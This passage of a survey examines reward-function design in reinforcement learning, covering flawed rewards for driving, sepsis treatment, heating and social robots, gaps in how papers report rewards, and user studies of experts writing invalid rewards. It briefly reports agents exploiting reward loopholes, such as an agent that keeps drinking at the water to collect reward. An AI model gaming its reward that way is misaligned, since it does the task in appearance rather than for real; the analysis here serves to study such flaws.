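The reward does worse on the crash comparison. A full drive earns 100, a car that never moves earns 0, and a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway earns 49, which is 50 for progress minus a crash penalty of 1. The reward therefore ranks crashing halfway above staying parked, as did most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues tested. On a 1 km training route, the penalty equals ten metres of progress, so any car that covers more than ten metres per crash earns more than a parked car.

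Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept T small so that an untrained agent would not be penalised for setting off, which reflects the same worry about frozen agents. A small T also matches the benchmark. A car that collides halfway along the route and stops for good gets a driving score of about 33, using a typical factor of 0.65 for one infraction, while a parked car gets 0. Agreement with the metric was one of Jaeger and colleagues' principles, but a reward designed to follow the metric will also copy its faults.

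Their nuPlan version fixes this incidentally. Scenes there last 15 seconds, and cars drove aggressively because they could earn nothing more after completing the route. The team therefore made 60 of the 100 points a survival bonus, spread evenly over the scene. A car that stands still now earns 60 points, and one that crashes halfway through both the route and the scene earns about 50. The reward still favors very risky driving, since driving scores higher than standing still once more than about one trip in five avoids a crash.

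### Sepsis

Several groups have used hospital records to train agents that recommend doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) compares the reward functions in several of these papers. Some depend only on survival, which makes them simple and hard to get wrong but very sparse. Others add intermediate rewards. According to the paper, one of these, based on the predicted risk of death, lacks the guarantee that makes potential-based shaping safe.

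The best-known reward design comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017). It gives +15 if the patient survives intensive care and −15 if not. At each earlier step, it penalises rising lactate and a high or rising SOFA score. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and SOFA is a standard measure of organ failure. *medDreamer* (2025) uses nearly the same form.

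The lactate term has a flaw that a few lines of arithmetic expose. It passes each change in lactate through tanh, a function that never exceeds 1 in size, so that one large change cannot swamp the rest. Suppose the weight is −2, the value in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and a patient's lactate jumps by 3 units in one step, then falls by 1 unit in each of the next three:

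jump: −2 × tanh(3) = −1.99

three falls: 3 × 2 × tanh(1) = +4.57

The patient is back where they started, and the agent has gained 2.58. Without the cap, the rise and the fall would cancel. The bicycle agent could also gain reward from a round trip. An agent that learns from records can't experiment on patients, so it may never find a treatment that produces this pattern, even though the reward favours one.

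The 2026 papers still use the organ-failure score. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its sepsis reward from a smoothed version of the score, on the grounds that it suits step-by-step treatment better than the final outcome alone. Anyone who adopts the benchmark therefore relies on the same substitute measure. *medR* (2026) proposes an automated way of designing clinical rewards. Its team tried an earlier reward for managing ventilators, but it produced too few informative numbers for their group of patients, so they used another. They concluded that a fixed reward may not carry over from one group of patients to another, even within one dataset.

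### Traffic signals and heating

The usual goal of traffic light control is to shorten journeys, but one signal change has no clear effect on anyone's total travel time. Designers therefore reward quantities such as queue length, usually combined in a weighted sum. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) criticises these sums because nothing in transport theory guarantees that maximising them minimises travel time, and because small changes in the weights can lead to very different results.

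A survey of papers on traffic signal control can't show how much the reward matters, because the papers also differ in their junctions, traffic and measures of success. Cabrejas Egea (2020) made this point in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* and compared a range of rewards on one simulated junction in Greater Manchester, judging them all by total waiting time.

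In heating, a 2025 review by Togashi covered 79 studies and found 68 reward structures whose designers had chosen the weights by trial, according to *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026). *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) adds that such weights may not transfer from one setting to another.

Liebeskind and colleagues then measured what a weight does. They simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and used the reward

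r = −energy − w × degrees outside the comfort range

with twelve values of w from 0.02 to 2. At the lowest weights, the best policy was never to switch the heating on. This is the parked car in another form, and their published figures are enough to predict it. Over two weeks, an unheated house accumulated 2,390 degree-hours of discomfort, an average of about 7 degrees outside the range. A controller that kept the house comfortable used energy worth 104 in the units of the reward and left 6.5 degree-hours. Never heating therefore beats that controller whenever

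2,390w < 104 + 6.5w, or w < 0.044

Most of the change in energy use occurred between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. At a weight of 2, two learning algorithms and a conventional planning controller differed by at most 2% in energy use. Treating comfort as a strict requirement instead of a weighted penalty raised energy use by 7% to 33%. In this one simulated house, the form of the objective affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did, yet papers that compare algorithms usually report a single weight.

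### Robots among people

Studies of robots that move through crowds now share a common reward. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) reports that every work it surveys rewards arrival and penalises collisions and coming uncomfortably close to a person. *Sensing, Social, and Motion Intelligence in Embodied Navigation* (2025) describes the typical navigation reward as a weighted sum of success, progress, safety and effort. Neither survey works out how much risk a robot would take under these rewards.

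The numbers in individual papers make that easy. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) also gives 1 for the goal, but −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an object. Assume that a collision ends the trip and that a robot which stays put earns 0, and leave out the smaller terms. For the 2026 reward, the indifference point p solves

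0 = p × 1 − 0.5 × (1 − p), so p = 1/3

Setting off is worthwhile if the robot reaches its goal once for every two people it hits. Under the 2020 reward, it could hit four people for each time it reaches its goal. Both rewards still rank staying put above a collision that is certain to happen. A slow robot bumping into someone is much less serious than a car crash, but it's hard to imagine a hospital or an airport accepting either rate.

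The penalty for coming too close has a different weakness, because in both papers it starts at 20 centimetres whatever the situation. A 20-centimetre gap is normal in a packed lift but alarming in an empty corridor, and the penalty is the same in both. *SocNavGym* (2023) criticises the popular form of this penalty for ignoring social context, and proposes learning people's discomfort from their own ratings.

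## What papers leave out about their rewards

With a few lines of arithmetic, a reader can check whether a reward function penalizes crashes too lightly, but papers often leave out some of the numbers this requires. The reader needs the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, as well as the units of every measured quantity and any clipping or scaling that the program applies before the agent receives the reward.

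### How one missing detail changes the best policy

Suppose a paper prints only the formula of the invented driving reward, which gives 1 per metre of progress, −100 for a collision, and, at every step, −0.1 for each metre between the car and the lane centre. A reader can't tell from this whether a collision ends the episode. Suppose also that a barrier blocks the road halfway along the 1,000-metre route, and the car can wait in front of it or push through. Waiting earns 500. If a collision ends the episode, pushing through earns 500 − 100 = 400, so the car should wait. If the episode continues, the car completes the route and earns 1,000 − 100 = 900, so it should push through.

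The step length can also reverse which choice is best. Suppose roadworks cover the last 100 metres, and the car has to pass them at 2 metres per second, three metres from the lane centre. This takes 50 seconds and earns 100 for progress, while the lane term subtracts 0.3 per step. At ten steps per second, the lane term subtracts 0.3 × 500 = 150 in total, so the car does better to stop where the roadworks begin. With steps of 0.4 seconds, it subtracts 0.3 × 125 = 37.5, so the car does better to drive on.

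Without a discount, this reward also gives the car no incentive to drive faster, since a slow drive and a fast one both earn 1,000. Any discount factor below 1 favours the faster drive. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) lists a similar case among common errors: if the only reward is for reaching the goal and there is no discount, episodes of 10 and 10,000 steps have the same return.

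Clipping is easy to overlook because it often happens outside the reward function. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes the usual practice of clipping every reward to between −1 and 1 for agents that play Atari video games, so that the same settings work for games with very different scores. A reward of 1,000 then becomes 1. With the same clipping, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would still get a driving reward of 1 per step, but a step with a collision would give −1 instead of −99. Hitting a fallen branch would reduce the car's total reward by 2, while steering two metres off centre for five seconds to avoid it would reduce the total by 10. The car would therefore get more reward by hitting the branch, provided the episode continues after a collision.

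### What ten driving papers left out

Of the ten focus papers in the driving audit, only the one on CIRL gave its full problem specification. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues marked what they learned through correspondence, so the gaps can be counted by type. The table counts an item as a gap if any part of it came from correspondence or if it remained uncertain.

| Paper | Reward function | Discount factor | Termination or time limit | Time step |
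|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive | gap | gap | gap | |
| Chen and colleagues | gap | | gap | |
| CARLA | | gap | | gap |
| Huegle and colleagues | | gap | | |
| Isele and colleagues | | gap | | |
| Jaritz and colleagues | | gap | | gap |
| CIRL | | | | |
| Min and colleagues | | | gap | gap |
| Wang and colleagues | gap | | | |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | gap | gap | | |

The discount factor is the most common gap, perhaps because many researchers treat it as a setting of the algorithm.

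Leaving out a unit can change the result of an audit about tenfold. The collision penalty in LeTS-Drive grows with the square of the car's speed, and the auditors learned from a letter that the speed is in metres per second. At the speed they assumed, the penalty is about 2,330. A reader who guessed kilometres per hour, the unit in CIRL's reward, would get about 24,200 and conclude that the function favours driving only if the car covers about 11 km per crash, when the true figure is about 1 km.

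A discount factor is hard to interpret without the time step. Chen and colleagues' program calculates a reward every 0.1 seconds, but the agent receives the sum of four rewards every 0.4 seconds, and the discount applies once per sum. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten seconds ahead counts for 78% of its value. A reader who assumed the discount applied every 0.1 seconds would calculate 37%.

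Some details remained uncertain even after the letters. The CARLA paper's first author only suspected that the discount factor was 0.99. Min and colleagues' first author did not know how much simulated time a step covered, so the auditors assumed 30 steps per second. That assumption hardly matters here because, on the auditors' assumed 1 km route, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked unless each step lasts more than about 2.9 seconds. That is implausibly long for the gap between two simulator frames.

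The auditors could also rarely tell whether an agent treated running out of time as a real ending. Patterson and colleagues explain why this matters with a task in which the agent receives a penalty of 1 per step until it reaches a goal. States near the goal are valuable because few penalties remain. If the program treats a time-out as an ending, the agent wrongly learns that few penalties remain from the state it was in when time ran out.

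### Naming a benchmark is not enough

The name of a standard benchmark can cover several tasks, so a paper that gives only the name may leave the task unclear. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Early versions let an episode run for as long as the agent needed, often a few thousand steps early in training, while a later, widely used version stops it after 200. Patterson and colleagues trained the same algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits gave better average scores and much less variation between runs, partly because they cap how low a run's score can go.

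Atari games have a similar problem with termination. Many of them give the player several lives, and a software library can end the episode when the player loses one life or when the game is over. Castro found that two popular libraries, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, end it at the first lost life by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. He trained a standard agent both ways and found that the choice can have a large effect on its score. A paper that names the games but not the library and its settings therefore leaves the termination condition open. (Maintainers have also changed the rewards in some benchmarks, so the version number matters too.)

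### Do incomplete papers have worse rewards?

Knox and colleagues conjecture that papers that omit details of the problem specification tend to have more flaws in their rewards. They did not test this, but their reasoning is that a designer who has to write down the full specification, and why they chose it, may notice problems along the way.

The ten papers neither support nor refute a link between complete reporting and better reward design. Only the CIRL paper describes its reward completely, and that reward includes shaping and ranks crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked. The two rewards that rank these outcomes correctly, those of LeTS-Drive and of Isele and colleagues, come from papers that omit details. One complete paper is too few to estimate a correlation.

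A proper test would need a larger sample and separate scores for completeness and flaws. But nobody can check a reward for flaws if the paper doesn't describe it. Auditors would again have to write to the authors, and those who reply may be more careful than those who don't.

### Counts from other surveys

Larger surveys of reporting mostly count things other than reward details. *Improving Reproducible Deep Learning Workflows with DeepDIVA* (2019) includes a table of figures from a talk on 50 reinforcement learning papers at major machine learning conferences. About 55% of the papers linked to code. All the learning algorithm's settings were available for the proposed method in 90% of papers, but only 60% had them for the methods it was compared against. The table has no row for reward functions or termination conditions.

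In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) report that Gundersen and Kjensmo examined 400 papers from two general AI conferences and found none that documented every variable needed to reproduce its results. Moumni and colleagues also compared ten works related to their own project, a simulated system that assigns electric cars to charging stations. Three of the ten reported checking the reward's units or whether switching off a reward component removed its effects. The ten are not a random sample, and some don't train reinforcement learning agents, so this count is not an estimate for the field.

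The 2026 review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that most surgical robotics studies release neither their training code nor their algorithm settings, and that fewer than 20% give statistics over several training runs. That assessment doesn't cover missing reward details. Of these figures, only the driving audit's one in ten directly measures whether a reader could reconstruct the task, and it comes from ten papers, none later than 2020.

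### Checklists and Reward Reports

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors complete a reproducibility checklist. One question is whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, with or without released code. According to the guidelines, reprinted in *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025), reviewers will view a "No" unfavorably. *DyJR* (2026), a paper on training language models, still answers "No", explaining that exact replication of some secondary studies needs further parameters and records.

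The question is very broad. It doesn't mention rewards, termination or time steps, and an author who has never thought of the step length as part of the task could honestly answer "Yes". Castro gives more specific advice, asking for the formal specification of the environment, the versions of all software libraries, and the discount factors used both in training and in scoring the result. In Atari research the two usually differ, because agents learn with a discount and papers report scores without one.

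A more ambitious proposal is to document the reasons for a reward as well as its formula. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) suggested a document modelled on those that already exist for datasets and trained models, and Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) developed the format in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. A Reward Report has six sections, on the system's basic details, its goals, the people and institutions it affects, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. Designers have to explain how they built the reward, how they scaled its terms against each other, how they measure each term, and when those measurements are valid. They also list any measures they used to tune the system but left out of the reward, and known cases of reward hacking in the same field. A changelog records each later revision and the reason for it.

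Answers to these questions would provide much of what Knox and colleagues could learn only from letters, including whether designers chose the weights by trial and error. However, the format is for deployed systems that people keep updating, and its worked examples include a chatbot and a film recommender. It covers the planning horizon but has no separate entries for the discount factor, termination conditions or time step, so a designer could fill in every section and still leave the task ambiguous. Gilbert and colleagues don't test whether filling in the format leads to better rewards.

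### Is released code enough?

Published code could arguably make all this documentation unnecessary, because it contains every weight and every clipping operation, while a prose description can leave things out or get them wrong. An auditor with working code can run it and add up the rewards.

Many teams don't publish their code, and some can't. *Focal Reward* (2026), for example, withholds its code because of an industry collaboration and instead describes in the text how its reward is constructed. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, reviewers can't reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution.

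Published code can also leave doubt about what ran. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known experiment with Soft Actor-Critic, a popular learning algorithm, on a simulated running robot. They used the original code but followed the paper's procedure, and their average score was lower than the published one. The code contained three practices that the paper didn't mention. Adding one of them, taking 10,000 random actions at the start, brought the average close to the published score. They also found two versions of the code that connects the agents to the simulator, and could not tell which one the original team used for a competing algorithm. One version seemed to treat time-outs as real ends of an episode, which may have put that competitor at a disadvantage.

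A written description is useful mainly because it records what the designers intended. Code alone shows only what the program computes, so a reader can't always tell a mistake from a choice. Moumni and colleagues counted something as a defect in their charging benchmark only after establishing, among other things, what the program should have done. Their documents described a network with 17 inputs, but the one they trained had 13 because nobody had connected the four that describe the stations' power. Networks trained with 13 and 17 inputs chose different actions in about 16% of recorded situations, although the effect on overall results was too small to detect in seven training runs.

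The same audit found two faults in the reward. The program divided an already scaled distance by a scaling constant, which shrank the penalty for a detour at the end of a trip to at most a ten-thousandth of its intended size. It also clipped rewards to between −2 and 1, even in experiments that were supposed to run without clipping. The clipping happened just after the reward function returned its value, so someone reading only that function would have missed it.

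A full description takes little space. For the invented driving reward, it would be enough to add the following: Distances are in metres, steps last 0.1 seconds and the program does not clip rewards. Episodes end on arrival, on collision or after 360 seconds, and the agent does not treat a time-out as a terminal state. Training uses a discount factor of 0.99, but the reported returns are undiscounted.

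## Watching experts write reward functions

All eight driving teams that described how they designed their reward functions had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspected, from informal conversations, that researchers in many other fields do the same. Booth and colleagues, who include three of the driving auditors, asked practitioners how they write reward functions and then watched 30 people write them.

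### What 24 practitioners reported

The survey went to people at two large companies and two American research universities who had all designed a reward function in the past year. Of the 24 who completed it, 22 (92%) had used trial and error to design their most recent one. Half had designed it for a robotics task. Fifteen had based it at least partly on someone else's reward function, so a flaw in one project can be repeated in the next.

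They also said how they judged a reward while tuning it. Eighteen watched the trained agent, 15 plotted a performance metric, and 6 plotted the return. Only two used the check that takes the least effort, scoring example drives, games or other episodes, which is roughly what the crash comparison in the driving audit does.

Seven of the 24 respondents had seen an agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it. This fits the driving auditors' suspicion that trial and error had removed the worst loopholes before publication. The respondents were volunteers, but 22 out of 24 is a large enough majority that a random sample would probably show the same habit.

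### The Hungry Thirsty task

For the observed sessions, Booth and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid task that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. An agent spends 200 time steps on a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each step it moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which has a 10% chance of returning at each step.

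The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a designer has four numbers to choose:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

Booth and colleagues write such a reward as [a, b, c, d]. In this notation, the task metric is itself a reward, [0, 0, 1, 1]. Every learning algorithm available in the study could learn from it, so participants could have used the metric as their reward function.

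### An hour with each of 30 experts

The participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were doctoral students, five were master's students, seven were advanced undergraduates and one was a postdoctoral researcher. To count as experts, they had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth.

Each participant had an hour and received $40, with another $10 if their agent ranked among the ten best. They chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and talked aloud as they worked while an experimenter took notes. During training, the software plotted the true task metric and the return under the participant's own reward, and mapped where the agent spent its time. Five minutes before the end, participants submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings.

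Twenty-eight of the 30 experts tried more than one reward function, and the average was 4.1. Twenty-nine (97%) shaped the reward, although the task did not require it.

To test whether a submitted reward was valid, Booth and colleagues used value iteration. This method calculates the best policy from the rules of the environment, without any trial-and-error learning. It gives every state s a value V(s) and repeatedly updates it:

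V(s) ← the highest average, over the possible actions, of r + γV(s′)

The updates stop when the values barely change, and the best policy always takes the action with the highest average. Booth and colleagues did this once with the metric as the reward and once with the participant's reward and discount factor. They then ran both policies for 100 episodes. If the two policies kept the agent fed for equally many steps, the reward was valid for that layout. No learning algorithm is involved, so a failure can't be blamed on poor training. (It can come from the discount factor, since the test uses the participant's own.)

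| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water furthest apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

Participants had to write one reward that works in every layout. By that standard, 16 of the 30 submitted an invalid reward, although the task involved just four numbers and they could have read a correct answer off the instructions.

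### Why one agent never leaves the water

A participant labelled P25 submitted the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], explaining that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and escaping thirst matters more than escaping hunger. This is a sensible ranking of individual states, but the agent's rewards add up over time. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.3 per step until the episode ends.

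Compare a trip to the food when nine steps separate it from the water. In a simplified version, the agent walks out without becoming thirsty, eats once, and walks back thirsty:

nine steps out: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7

one meal: 1.0

nine thirsty steps back: 9 × (−1.0) = −9.0

total: −5.3 over 19 steps, or about −0.28 per step

Staying at the water is clearly better. In the real task, the agent becomes thirsty at random. It will often have to turn back early, but if it reaches the food, it can eat about ten times, on average, before it becomes thirsty. Suppose it does eat ten times, and the tenth meal leaves it fed but thirsty. The trip then earns 2.7 + 9 − 0.35 − 9 = 2.35 over 28 steps, or about 0.08 per step, still well below 0.3. Value iteration also shows that the best policy under P25's reward is to keep drinking forever.

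Another participant, P23, submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners. It is invalid when they are furthest apart, because the longer walk makes going for food less rewarding than standing at the water, which earns 0.5 per step. A lucky trip with ten meals earns about 0.68 per step when the food is three steps away, but about 0.48 when it is nine steps away.

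During the session, P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. However, the reward function P23 submitted gives 0.5 for that state.

Booth and colleagues summarised every statement in the session transcripts, then grouped the 990 summaries into 212 narrow themes and those into 10 broad ones. Most participants (83%) talked, as P25 did, about which states are better or worse. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Booth and colleagues call this focus on individual states myopic and consider it the main cause of the invalid rewards. The driving rewards that favour crashing over staying parked likewise go wrong only when they are added up.

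The transcripts also show that participants reasoned in different ways. Half of them named a specific error before they changed a reward, which is a sensible way to debug. Others relied on hearsay ("I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important") or, like P28, ranked the states and gave one of them "some arbitrary small value". Many switched between methods within the hour.

### How many participants overfit their rewards

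Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had tuned their rewards too closely to one algorithm. They trained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a submitted reward as overfit if any reward the participant had abandoned beat it by a set margin under any of the three. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit by this measure.

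In the clearest example, P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, one of the three algorithms, the agent stayed fed for about 28 steps per training episode under the abandoned reward and about 0.2 under the submitted one.

The 68% figure is less solid than the validity results. The margin was 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, or only 4 steps per 200-step episode. A participant who tried four rewards had abandoned three, each tested with three algorithms, which gave nine chances to exceed the margin. The test also didn't account for the algorithm and settings the participant had used. It therefore shows that participants often passed over a reward that would have worked better in another setup, but not that the submitted reward was especially good with their own algorithm and settings, which is what overfitting usually means. Under a stricter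 measure, which averages over the three algorithms before comparing rewards, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit. A separate computation with 5,196 rewards for the same task gives firmer evidence.

### How far one small grid can be trusted

With 30 participants, the 47% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and it also depends heavily on the task. Only a third of the first 12 participants, who had the larger grid, wrote a reward that was valid in its hardest layout. Booth and colleagues introduced a smaller grid because those participants were struggling, and 10 of the 18 who used it wrote a reward that was valid in its hardest layout. Another grid would presumably have given a different figure, so 53% is not an estimate of the share of published rewards that are invalid.

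The study's task was easier than real reward design in several ways. Participants knew the exact task metric, saw it plotted during training, and had only four numbers to set, whereas designers of a driving reward usually have no agreed metric and many more terms. But real designers have weeks and colleagues, while participants had time for only a handful of training runs. The food and water also moved to new corners each time participants trained an agent, so an improvement from one run to the next could have come from a better reward or just from a shorter walk.

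The form that participants filled in may also have encouraged the myopic approach. They had to enter one number per state, and it's natural to do that by rating how good each state is. People who assign a value to a collision or a metre of progress might think differently. But the habit also appears without this form. Knox and Stone had already found that people without expertise are similarly short-sighted when they train an agent by giving it feedback.

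Most of the participants were students, and one course was enough to qualify. More experienced designers might do better, though a later experiment with people who hold advanced degrees gives little reason for confidence. The study shows that people with training in the field can write an invalid reward for a very simple task even when the true metric is on the screen. It also gives a plausible explanation for why this happens.

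### Scoring a reward against ranked behaviour

If designers go wrong by judging single moments, it might help to make them compare whole episodes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. (A trajectory is the record of what happened in an episode.) A person who knows the task ranks some trajectories, or mixtures of them, from best to worst. The reward function ranks the same ones by return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree:

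σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete reversal. Potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged in tasks without a fixed end if the compared trajectories start the same way.

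Their example is a reward that gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash then averages 4, so the reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, which most people would not do. The reward's ranking agrees with most people's on five of the six possible pairs and disagrees on one, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

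The example also shows that the coefficient can reveal a flaw only if somebody thought to include behaviour that exhibits it. Without the gamble, the three remaining pairs are all in the right order, and the same reward scores a perfect 1. The coefficient also counts every pair equally, so a dangerous tolerance for crashes lowers the score no more than a trivial disagreement does.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the idea on 11 practitioners, again with Hungry Thirsty. In each round, a participant saw two rewards and had to choose the one that better matched a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each participant did four rounds with the rewards alone, four with the coefficients added, and four with the coefficients and a chart of the rankings. They picked the reward that trains better agents 65% of the time with the rewards alone, 93% with the coefficients, and 95% with the chart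 as well. They also reported a much lighter workload when they had this help.

The improvement is less surprising than it looks because the "expert" ranking came from the task metric itself, so the coefficient gave participants a summary of the right answer. In practice, someone has to do the ranking, and the study did not count the time that takes.

The 65% may be the more informative figure. In 11 of the 12 published pairs, the worse reward function gives a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, and the better one gives zero or less. In the remaining pair, the better function still gives the lower number for that state. A participant who noticed that a positive number there rewards the agent for waiting at the water could have answered every question correctly, yet more than half did no better than guessing when given only the reward functions. Because nearly all the pairs involve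 this one mistake, the study provides little evidence about whether people can spot other kinds.

### Eight weights for a lunar lander

In a second experiment, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 other practitioners to write rewards rather than choose them. The participants, who all had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work, set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. They saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preference for each pair, and could adjust the weights as often as they liked. Five participants saw the return of each clip under their current weights, and the other six saw both the return and the coefficient. Unlike in the usual trial and error, nobody trained an agent during the session.

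Afterwards, the researchers trained agents on each final reward and measured how often the agents landed on the pad. The table lists the participants by their final coefficient.

| Final coefficient | Saw the coefficient | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | no | 0% |
| 0.64 | no | 99% |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% |
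| 0.61 | no | 0% |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | no | 0% |
| 0.24 | no | 0% |

The average success rate was 63% for those who saw the coefficient and 20% for those who didn't. With so few people, the difference is barely statistically significant. The coefficient also predicts training results imperfectly. A reward that scored 0.62 produced perfect landings, while one that scored 0.68 produced none. The reward that scored 0.73 gives 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It expresses the goal well but is sparse, so it may have been hard for agents to learn from.

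Some of the failures look like sign errors. In this task, a negative weight on distance rewards the lander for approaching the pad, but two participants, one in each group, chose a positive weight, which rewarded it for moving away. A third participant gave a reward of 20 for crashing. None of these three reward functions led to a landing on the pad. The crash bonus may have been deliberate, because the expert had preferred a quick crash to a long hover that ends in a crash, and the participant might have been trying to capture that preference.

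Four of the five participants without the coefficient ended with a reward function under which the lander never landed on its pad. They could see the returns of whole trajectories throughout, so showing people these totals is evidently not enough to prevent this failure. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so even the successful ones needed many attempts.

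Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a method that doesn't require designers to set weights by hand. The designer first asks why each objective matters until only basic ones remain, such as saving time or avoiding collisions, and picks a measurable quantity for each. One algorithm then removes redundant quantities, and another finds the weights by asking which of two imagined outcomes the designer prefers. Each answer rules out part of the remaining range of weights. The designer never has to say what a single time step is worth, which should help with the myopia that Booth and colleagues saw. Choosing the quantities still takes judgement. The worked example uses peak acceleration or jerk to measure collisions, but both also rise when a car brakes hard to avoid one.

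### Stating goals instead of rewards

People might do better if they stated what they want without using numbers. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared the two approaches with people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as where a suitcase is. A reward was a table of scores for taking a certain action while a certain fact holds. In the main experiment, 15 participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour.

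Participants got 8 of 45 goals right (18%) and 21 of 45 rewards (47%), although the researchers had expected goals to be easier. The most common mistake with goals was to include facts that are true only partway through the task. If the robot picks up a suitcase and puts it down again, "the robot is holding the suitcase" can't be part of the final state, but a reward can give points for it along the way.

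The marking slightly favoured rewards, because a reward counted as correct even if it also allowed unintended behaviour, while an incomplete goal counted as wrong. Without the four rewards that benefited, the score for rewards falls to 38%, still about twice the score for goals. The gap disappeared when the videos showed more clearly which facts had stopped being true. Five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In a third version, which used only the suitcase task, 15 people scored facts without reference to actions and got 67% of both goals and rewards right.

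Another 15 participants did the reverse task, picking which of three videos matched a given goal or reward. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. People still much preferred goals. In the main writing experiment, writing rewards took about 80% longer and more mental effort, and 87% of participants found goals easier to specify.

Rani and colleagues tested untrained people on short tasks with no randomness, in which the agent can't get stuck in a loop. Their participants therefore didn't face P25's problem, a small reward that the agent can collect indefinitely, so the results don't show that untrained people write rewards as well as the experts in Hungry Thirsty. Both groups made rewards more complicated than necessary. Of the untrained participants' 21 correct rewards in the main experiment, 16 contained more scores than the task needed, and nearly all the experts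 shaped a reward that needed no shaping.

### When a language model does the tuning

Since these studies began, researchers have come to use language models for much of the trial and error. The model writes several reward functions, a program trains agents on them, and the model revises the code based on the results. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), rewards written this way typically far surpass human-written ones. The researchers compared six such methods and tested 30 design choices, many of which they had devised themselves, and found that only four clearly helped. Further rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

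Automation makes this process much faster, which matters where each trial is slow. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025) puts the time to test a single reward in simulations of the human body at 12 to 72 hours. But somebody still has to decide whether the resulting behaviour is right, and most of the surveyed practitioners did that by watching it.

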